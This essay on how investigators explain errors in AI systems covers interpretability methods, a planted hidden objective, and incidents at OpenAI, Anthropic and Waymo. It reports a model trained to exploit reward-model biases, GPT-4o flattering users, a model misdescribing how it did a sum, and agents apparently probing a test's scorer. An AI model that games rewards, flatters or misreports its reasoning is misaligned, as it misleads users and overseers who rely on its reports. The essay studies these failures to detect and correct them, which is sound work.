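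The village would have to ask the camera's supplier, who might have bought the network from another company and never seen the photographs. Anyone can download the parameters of DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek has not published the model's training text, so outsiders can't check whether any passage made 3 July a likely answer, or whether the text included Kalai's real birthday.

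## Can the cause of an error be found inside the network?

Anyone who downloads DeepSeek-V3 can compute every number the network produces when it gives a wrong birthday, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network, try to work that out. Their work addresses the farmer's question about the computation that led from the photograph to the output "wolf".

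### Why reading the parameters is not enough

Unlike the spam filter's named inputs, most units inside a layered network have no single meaning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) notes that a typical unit in a language model responds to several unrelated things. The likely reason is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units and so has to spread each feature over many of them. A feature is any property the network represents, such as snow in a photograph or a familiar name in a question.

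Suppose two units in the village's camera have to represent three features.

| In the photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | 0 |
| Collar | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Forest | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Snow and collar | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Snow, collar and forest | 0 | 0 |

A later layer can check for a feature by multiplying the two values by that feature's own pair of numbers and adding the results. If the photograph contains only snow, the check gives 1 for snow and −0.5 for each of the others, so ignoring negative results leaves the right answer. With snow and a collar, it gives 0.5 for each of them and −1 for forest, so the signal is weaker but the answer is still correct. With all three, the values cancel out, and later layers receive the same numbers as they would for a photograph with none of them.

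The scheme works as long as few features occur together, and in a large network most features are absent from any one input. But an investigator who finds unit 1 at −0.5 can't tell whether that value indicates a collar or a forest. Switching unit 1 off to test for snow would also disturb the other two features.

### Splitting the activity into features

To undo the mixing, researchers train a second network. The version in Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on Anthropic's method, is called a cross-layer transcoder. Each layer of a language model usually has two parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, and a block of ordinary units then processes the information at each token. The transcoder receives the same input as these blocks and has to reproduce their output, using far more units but activating only a few at a time. Its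 loss is roughly

loss = (true output − reproduced output)² + λ × penalty for active features

where λ sets how much accuracy the transcoder gives up to keep most of its units at zero. Because so few can be active at once, each tends to settle on one recognisable thing. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

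Researchers then name a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most, a method that is prone to error. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the mistake because they had tested the feature on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and nobody can run such a complete test on a feature for "harmful request".

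The transcoder is also an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the original blocks of a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder, then compared the two versions' next-token predictions on prompts that were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. The predictions matched half the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the difference back in as "error nodes". The total then matches the original exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

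### From features to a tested explanation

The next step is to link the features into a graph for one output. The link from feature A to feature B has the value

contribution of A to B = activity of A × weight from A to B

and the contributions arriving at B add up to its activity, before a threshold that switches weak features off. This is the same kind of list that the owner of the spam filter could print, repeated for every feature along the way. To keep the sums exact, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention pattern fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. They then remove the weaker nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained, but a graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Researchers group related features by hand to make it readable.

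When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model completed it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

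The graph describes the copy, so the last step is to change the original model and check how its output changes. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. The researchers also ran a sentence about Oakland, noted which features represented California, and put those in place of the Texas features, and the model answered "Sacramento". A swap like this is better evidence than suppression, because almost any damage to a network might stop it from writing "Austin", but few kinds of damage would make it write "Sacramento" instead.

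### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 by a method that schools don't teach. One group of features computed a rough sum, in which a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. Another group used only the last digits and a memorised fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method instead, writing that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens.

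Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of academic references, the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature was active because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the model's answer from 1995 to 1998, as expected from their account of the feature.

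The same analysis would matter if the model had wrongly answered 85. A teacher would conclude that it had failed to carry the 1, and the model would probably give the same explanation if asked. But the fault would more likely lie in the network's rough estimate. If that had come out at 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85. Practice at carrying would then not help the model, and its explanation would have misled the developers.

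### The paper Karpathy didn't write

The other case is a real error. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, it said it could not confidently name one.

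By default, features that lead the model to decline are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When a question mentions someone the model has learned a lot about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the ones for declining. Karpathy's name activated some of these "known" features, which suppressed the features for declining. The model then gave an answer, although it apparently could not recall a paper of his.

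To test this, the researchers suppressed the "known" features in the Karpathy question, and the model eventually declined to answer. When they activated the same features in a question about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise, it made up an answer about which sport he played.

This explains one error more fully than the argument by Kalai and colleagues about incentives to guess. The model treats a familiar name as a known answer, and a developer could look for the same fault in other questions. But this explains only why the model answered at all. Lindsey and colleagues offer only a reasonable guess that it picked that title because Karpathy and the paper are both associated with deep learning. The explanation also leaves open why training tied familiarity to knowledge, which is a question about the training data.

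Some tests also gave unexpected results. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer a question about Michael Jordan. The "known" features were only weakly active in the Karpathy question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The researchers would also have missed the cause if they had looked at the Karpathy question alone. The features for declining to answer were inactive, and the graphs normally leave out inactive features because there are tens of millions of them. The researchers found the ones for declining by comparing questions about known and unknown people. Someone investigating a different error would likewise need to compare it with a similar input that the model handles correctly.

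### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, made without a fixed standard for "satisfying". All their published cases come from that quarter, and even in these cases their explanations cover a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One common reason these graphs fail is that they treat the model's attention pattern as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and gave three lettered options. Claude answered B, and the graph showed that a feature marking the correct option had raised the probability of "B". It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, which was the step that most needed explaining. This is a serious gap for the study of errors, because experiments with misleading hints mostly use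 multiple-choice questions.

Tracing can also fail on unusual inputs. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model had refused. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and reproduced the model's computation poorly on other text. Inputs that provoke errors are often unusual too, so those errors may be hard to trace for the same reason.

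An experienced researcher usually gets the overall picture from a graph within one or two hours, and the tests take longer. That much time is reasonable for a serious accident but not for each of thousands of complaints. The method also needs a transcoder already trained for the model, and training one requires the model's parameters and a lot of computing power.

### Is 9.11 bigger than 9.8?

Many language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. In 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, looked for the cause in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by examining the model's own units instead of a transcoder's features. Its software picks out the units that matter most for an answer and groups them by descriptions written by another language model. For this question, the groups included units associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. The connection makes sense,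 since 11 September comes after 8 September, and verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 8. When the researchers switched off units of this kind, the model gave the right answer.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) gives a different account of the same error in the same model. It reports that the answer depends on the prompt's layout. The model was wrong every time when the prompt labelled the question and answer, 95 per cent of the time in the usual chat layout, and never when the question stood alone. Attention heads are the parallel parts of an attention layer, and the paper locates the repair in the even-numbered ones.

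Both accounts could be right. An association with Bible verses might explain why the model picks 9.11 over 9.8, and the attention heads might explain why it does so in one layout and not another. The numbers are the same in every layout, so the association can't explain the difference between layouts unless the layout changes how active the units linked to verses are. Researchers could measure that directly.

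The second account calls for caution. The experiment used a setting at which the model always picks the most probable token, so a thousand runs of one prompt are hardly more informative than one. The paper also reports that, in the layout that worked, the model had settled on the correct answer by layer 25. Its evidence is that the token "9" had a probability of 0.585 at that layer, compared with 0.003 in a layout that failed. But 9.8 and 9.11 both start with a 9, so this can't show which of them the model was about to write. Finally, a head's number is only its position in a list, and some heads could trade places without changing what the network computes, so a neat split in function between odd and even heads would be surprising.

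### What a claim about an internal cause has to show

Eftekharizadeh argues that researchers often treat four different findings as the same. The findings are that information about a cause is present in the network, that a method attributes an output to the units carrying that information, that changing those units changes the output, and that the network uses the information to produce the output. The information is a cause of the output only if the network uses it, and none of the first three findings proves that it does.

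For example, units that respond to Bible verses might be active whenever two numbers with dots appear, and might rank high because they do something else that is useful for comparing numbers. Switching them off might also change the answer just by disturbing the network. The question has only two likely answers, so a disturbance that stops the network from giving the wrong one will tend to produce the right one.

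The remedy is to compare the change with another that is as similar as possible but has nothing to do with the suspected cause:

specific effect = effect of the targeted change − effect of the matched change

For the verses, the matched change would be switching off the same number of equally active units that have no connection with the Bible. The choice of match can affect the conclusion. When Eftekharizadeh tried to remove the influence of the expert's opinion, the effect was clearly larger than that of a random alteration with similar geometry. By that standard he had found the cause, and only the tougher comparison with scrambled labels revealed a problem with that conclusion.

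He also requires researchers to choose where to intervene before they see the results. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried their interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. This is a sensible way to explore a network, but it makes the effects look stronger than they would at a layer chosen in advance. Lindsey and colleagues, however, named and grouped their features before measuring the effects of their interventions, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results. The two Anthropic papers also put more weight on changes in the model's answers than on changes in other features, some of which follow automatically from how the intervention works.

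If altering one set of units has no specific effect, the network may still use the same information somewhere else or in another form. Eftekharizadeh would therefore record the cause as "not established" rather than ruled out.

A good explanation should also predict the model's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find it. If the model treats decimals as verse numbers, it should fail on 9.7 and 9.12, where verse order and decimal order disagree, and succeed on 9.2 and 9.8, where they agree. Switching off the verse units should correct the answer for the first pair without changing the answer for the second. An explanation that passed both this test and the matched comparison would be about as well supported as the diagnosis of the SpamAssassin rule, though it would take far more work to reach.

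### A flaw planted on purpose

When an error arises naturally, investigators have no known cause to check their explanation against. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by deliberately training a flaw into a language model. They first trained the model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The model went on to exploit others, including some it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models.

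Four teams who did not know about the model's hidden aim then looked for anything worrying in the model and tried to explain it. Three of them had the model's parameters and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model requests and read its answers, and it did not find the aim. The successful teams' methods included examining the model's internal features, giving it unusual prompts, and searching the training data.

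The result shows that outsiders with full access can find a flaw of this kind, but it is weaker evidence that looking inside the network helps, because the three successful teams also had the training data, which included the documents about reward models. Four teams is also a very small sample. Repeating the experiment with some teams given only the training data and others only the internal features would show how much each contributes.

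Lindsey and colleagues traced individual answers in a model with the same hidden aim. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it replied "Chocolate". Suppressing the features that represent the reward models' mistakes changed the answer to "vegetables", so those features were a real cause. But the tracing showed that their contribution was weak. Ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, pushed the model towards chocolate more strongly, so training had apparently also built in a habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up. The suppression test alone would have missed this larger cause.

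The graphs also showed that the features for reward models' mistakes were active in every conversation with the assistant, even when the topic was unrelated. Nobody had planted this deliberately, and reading the model's answers would not have revealed it.

### The dispute over prospects

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would do less work on sparse autoencoders. These are closely related to transcoders, but a sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity at one point into features, whereas a transcoder imitates the computation between two points. The team had tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A simple linear classifier trained on the raw activity did better than one that used the autoencoder's features, including on kinds of request missing from the training data.

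Supporters of feature methods reply that the team could train the classifier only because it knew what to look for and had labelled examples of it. Lindsey and colleagues agree that simpler tools may be enough once someone has a hypothesis, but they expect finding the right hypothesis will often be the hardest part. Nobody would have trained a classifier for "familiar name that wrongly counts as a known answer" before seeing the graphs. This seems a fair defence when an error is unexplained. Still, the DeepMind result is a reason for caution, because if the features lose information that a simple classifier can use, an explanation built from them can lose it too.

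Researchers also disagree about the goal. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey with more than twenty authors, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish an ambitious approach, which aims to understand a network completely, from a pragmatic one, which judges methods by whether they help with particular safety tasks. They consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the crucial failures that tests of a model's behaviour miss, and they list false confidence from a partial understanding among the risks.

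Explaining a single error requires much less than a complete understanding of the network. The account of the Karpathy answer is useful although most of the network remains unexplained. Proving that a fault is absent is much harder. Lindsey and colleagues accept that if their method found nothing dangerous in a model, this would be only modest evidence of safety, because there is a considerable chance they would have missed something. If the camera supplier found features for snow feeding the "wolf" output, and confirmed this with a matched test, the village would learn something valuable, but a supplier who found no such features would still have to test the camera on huskies in snow.

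## What have investigations of real failures established?

Researchers usually test explanation methods on faults they have planted or questions they have picked. When a product goes wrong in public, investigators start with complaints and have to work out what changed. In several well-documented cases, the most useful evidence was ordinary: which version of the software was running, which settings a user had chosen, or what a person on duty had answered.

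### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's staff began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. OpenAI's account of the inquiry, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. ChatGPT used the words in metaphors, and at the time nobody found their frequency especially alarming.

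There were many more mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4, a few months later. OpenAI staff found that they were especially common among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy" in ChatGPT's settings. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread the word more evenly.

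But the Nerdy setting also added an instruction to the conversation, telling the model to use language playfully and acknowledge the strangeness of the world. The goblins could have come from this instruction alone, without any fault in training.

OpenAI therefore examined the reward it had used to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. Using Codex, its coding agent, staff compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, this reward gave higher scores to the answers containing either word.

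This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI found that the rates of goblin mentions with and without the instruction rose by nearly the same proportion during training. For example, if the rate with the instruction had risen from 100 to 300 mentions per 10,000 answers, the rate without it might have risen from 1 to about 3.

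### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI inferred from these measurements that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour, and suggested how. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Developers then reused some of the model's answers as demonstrations for supervised training, which made the habit stronger.

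A search of the demonstrations used to train GPT-5.5, the next model, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search doesn't establish whether the creatures came from Nerdy answers or how much they contributed to the habit.

The evidence about the reward has a similar gap. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured the tone rather than the word. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the otherwise unchanged answer, but it published no such test. Either way, the reward would have made goblins more common, because the policy gradient reinforces whatever accompanies a high score. But if the tone was responsible, another reward for playfulness could produce a different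 verbal tic.

Both rates would also have risen together if something else in the training had favoured creatures everywhere. The best test would be to train the same model again without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI removed the reward from later training, but it also filtered creature words out of the data, so if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, we couldn't tell which change had worked.

GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause. The model used the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's explanation predicts this, since the creatures were in the demonstrations, but so would any explanation in which they got there another way, so GPT-5.5 doesn't settle the question. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid goblins.

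OpenAI hasn't explained why goblins were the most common creature rather than, for example, dragons. It published percentages without the counts behind them and didn't give the size of the difference in reward. The company investigated itself, and nobody outside it has the reward scores and training data needed to check its work. The account is believable because OpenAI had little reason to hide a harmless quirk and blamed its own reward. An outside check would matter more if the fault had hurt someone.

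### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had investigated a more serious change. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and published a fuller account on 2 May.

The update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

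An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a second reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the second reward counts for 10 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.63. If it counts for 40 per cent, the honest answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72. Only the weighting has changed, so an investigator who checked each reward separately would find no difference.

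OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one by one. Going back to the old model got rid of the new behaviour, which is good evidence that the update caused it but doesn't show which part of the update was responsible.

The reasons for OpenAI's decision to release the update are much clearer. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the results of automatic tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. None of the checks before release measured flattery. OpenAI later said that releasing the update had been the wrong decision.

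### Worse answers from an unchanged model

Some bad answers from a learned system are caused by faults in the software that runs it, not by what it learned. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's post-mortem, published that September, traced the problem to three such faults.

The first bug sent some requests to servers that engineers had set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but after a routine change in how the company distributed work between servers, this rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour. The second, a configuration error on one type of chip, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a user who asked a question in English might get a few Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

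The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A language model's network produces a probability for each possible next token, and separate code picks one from the most probable. The compiler fault sometimes made this code drop the most probable token. If the network had given "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and the code dropped it, the user would have got some other word. Researchers who traced the features inside the network would have found that it favoured the right answer.

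Anthropic's engineers had been working around a related problem since December 2024. In August they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, and the removal exposed a deeper fault. This fault was hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The three faults also overlapped in time and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's usual tests had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

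Once the engineers had found the faults, they could explain them about as fully as one can explain the SpamAssassin rule, because people had written the code and could correct it. But a user who got a poor answer in August still couldn't tell whether one of these faults had caused it, because the model also made mistakes when everything was working.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Every US state requires traffic to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its side while students were getting off. A news report led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, to open an inquiry in October. NHTSA judged in its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around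 a stopped school bus* (2025), that similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Most of the evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses the year before. On 20 November, the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter listing 19 violations since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one case, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road in the mornings and afternoons when students were travelling. Waymo refused, as CBS News reported in *U.S. expands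 investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

Tanya Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email on behalf of NHTSA, asked Waymo whether it had a suitable software fix and planned a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, for 3,067 vehicles. (No cars had to go back to a garage, because a recall can consist of a software update, and Waymo had already installed this one between 5 and 17 November.)

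NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused this kind of problem until a software release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September. That release changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The recall update stopped the cars from treating getting out of the way as more important than waiting.

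This is a good contrastive explanation because it accounts for why the behaviour appeared in September even though the features were older. But Waymo did not describe how its engineers established the cause. It also linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, although the Austin district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. At least seven violations therefore either had another cause or lacked a confirmed link to this one.

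Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, does not think the explanation fits the videos. The explanation describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off too soon, but Koopman writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. He adds that a bus doesn't need anyone to clear its path while its stop arm is out, since it won't move until the children are on or off. The district's head of transport, Kris Hafezizadeh, also said that some cars hadn't stopped before reaching the bus, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

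### Did the update work?

Some of the five violations after 5 November may have involved cars without the update, which Waymo did not finish installing until 17 November. Any violations after that date involved updated cars. In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours collecting what it described as data on different light patterns and conditions. This suggests that its engineers were also investigating how well the cars recognised a bus's signals, a problem the recall document does not mention. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed.

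FOX 7 Austin reported in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) that the count had reached 24 by mid-January, with the latest violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The average had been 1.5 a week until 20 November. Five more violations occurred over the next seven and a half weeks, which included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. The rate therefore seems to have fallen, but the numbers are small and the holidays probably account for some of the drop.

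When it announced the recall, Waymo said it believed the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Koopman estimated the opposite. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so 24 violations come to 12 for every 100 cars, while he put the rate for human drivers at roughly 1 per cent. His comparison exaggerates the difference, because a taxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. It is harder to dismiss the district's finding that about 98 per cent of those who received a citation in the first half of the school year did not receive a second one. Drivers can learn from a citation, but Waymo's cars share their software and keep repeating a fault until engineers correct it.

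### The morning of 12 January

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened a separate investigation into the Austin incidents. Its preliminary report from March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of them almost step by step.

At about 7:55 on 12 January, a school bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction and put out its stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed,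 and there was no crash.

The recall's explanation doesn't seem to apply here. According to the NTSB, the car moved off after a human assistant had told it that the signals weren't active, and the report contains nothing about a priority vehicle in its way. If the assistant had answered "Yes", the car would presumably have stayed put. But the report doesn't explain why the car needed to query the assistant about a bus with flashing red lights, or why the assistant answered wrongly. The assistant may have had a poor picture or noticed that other drivers weren't stopping.

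The investigators have since added at least one more case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). By autumn the NTSB had not named a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It did so because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Both statements could be true even if the update helped, because most cars had the faulty release for only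 about two months before the update, while NHTSA had almost a year afterwards to find incidents. Outsiders can't calculate the incident rates because NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in its filing, according to Bot Mutiny's unsigned article *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Outsiders also don't know how much of the behaviour the cars had learned. Companies often train networks to predict what other road users will do, so the changed prediction method may well have been a network. The features that keep a car out of the way of a bus could be hand-written rules, which engineers could correct as directly as the date rule in SpamAssassin, or they could also have been learned. Koopman suspects that Waymo had switched to end-to-end learning, in which training shapes the whole path from the sensors to the steering. He had predicted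 that such systems would do well in normal traffic but would be hard to correct in rare situations. He says he is speculating about the switch, and Waymo's published explanation neither supports the idea nor rules it out.

### Comparing the causes

| Failure | Cause the investigators named | Evidence they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins | A reward for a playful style | Users' settings, reward scores, training data |
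| Flattery in GPT-4o | Several changes that together weakened the main reward | A list of the changes, the effect of going back |
| Claude's worse answers | Three faults in the software around the model | Server records, code, attempts to reproduce the faults |
| Waymo in autumn 2025 | A new prediction method that set off an older feature | Waymo's analysis of its own cars, mostly unpublished |
| Waymo on 12 January | None yet; the preliminary report describes a wrong answer from a remote assistant | Video and an account of the exchange |

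Only the first two causes lie clearly in what a model learned. In the published accounts, no investigator traced a computation inside a network or used the system's own explanation as the main evidence. They mostly compared versions, settings or servers to find out which ones had the fault. This works well for a fault that first appears with an update. If the village's camera had mistaken huskies in snow for wolves from its first day, the supplier would have had no earlier version to compare it with and would have had to start from the photographs.

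Most of these explanations are also about how often something happens. OpenAI can explain why goblins became common, but not why one appeared in a particular answer. The 12 January incident is different because a single recorded event, the assistant's "No", came between the car's stop and its departure. When the question is about a system's aims, there may be no such event to find. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 only that a group of OpenAI's agents had seemed to be trying mainly to find out how a test's scorer worked.

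A company can often correct a fault without fully explaining it, as Replit did when it separated its databases. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update before it knew which change had caused the problem. Waymo could have done what the district wanted and kept its cars away from school buses while it looked for the cause.

We can't infer from these cases how often such investigations succeed. Companies decide which of their own inquiries to publish, and they have little reason to write about a fault they couldn't explain. The Austin case became public largely because the buses had cameras that Waymo did not control. Koopman points out that the reports in Atlanta depended instead on somebody happening to see a car pass a bus.

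The cameras in Austin recorded what the cars did but not why they did it. On 12 January, they would have shown a Waymo car stop for a bus and then drive on too early, which is the behaviour described in the recall. Without the record of the question and its answer, investigators could easily have counted the incident as another failure of the update.

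## Do systems built to be understandable explain their errors better?

The engineers who traced Claude's worse answers could read the faulty code because people had written it. Some researchers want learned models to be readable too, so that investigators can examine them directly instead of applying LIME, Shapley values or feature graphs afterwards.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that medicine, criminal justice and similar fields should use only models that people can understand as they stand. She thinks that adding explanations to opaque models could do great harm, because it encourages people to go on using them. One of her examples of a readable model predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for

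- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The rules predict arrest for people who meet certain conditions, such as age and number of offences, and no arrest for everybody else. On records from Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula that American courts use. Someone who gets a wrong prediction can check whether the court had the wrong age or number of offences. If both are right, the rules are at fault, and anyone can see which one applied.

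This works only if the person can see the rules. CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, would have gained nothing from a simple formula that the rating company kept secret. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin wrote with David Carlson, therefore counts even simple models as black boxes if they are proprietary.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* retells the best-known case of people finding a fault by reading a model. A team at Pittsburgh's university medical centre wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk, so that the hospital could treat them as outpatients and keep its beds for others. The team tried neural networks and a method that produces readable rules. The networks were more accurate. But one of the rules would have sent pneumonia patients home if they also had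 asthma, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

The pattern was in the records because the hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, which worked so well that they did better than other patients. The records therefore showed how asthma patients fared with intensive care, but the model was supposed to help decide who needed care in the first place. A hospital that followed the rule would have stopped giving asthma patients the intensive care that had led to their good results.

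Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described the case in 2015, were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, but nobody could have found it by looking at the weights. The team could have corrected the networks for asthma once the rules had revealed the problem, but decided not to use them because they might have learned other dangerous patterns that the rules had not revealed.

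### Reading and editing an additive model

Caruana and colleagues then returned to pneumonia with a generalised additive model, which is readable but more flexible than a short list of rules. It has the form

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(breathing rate) + f₃(asthma) + …

The model turns this score into a risk with the same formula as the two-weight spam filter, in which each f simply multiplied a word count by a weight. Here each f can be a curve of any shape, and training sets the shape. The curve for age might stay flat until 60 and then climb steeply. A doctor can understand it from a plot, because the points for being 70 are the same whatever else is true of the patient. (Caruana's version also had some functions of two inputs, which a doctor can view as coloured grids.)

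The table shows invented scores for a 70-year-old with asthma. Suppose the hospital admits anyone with a predicted risk of death above 20 per cent.

| Term | As trained | After a doctor's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value b | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Age 70 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Fast breathing | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Asthma | −0.5 | 0 |
| Score | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| Risk | 14% | 21% |

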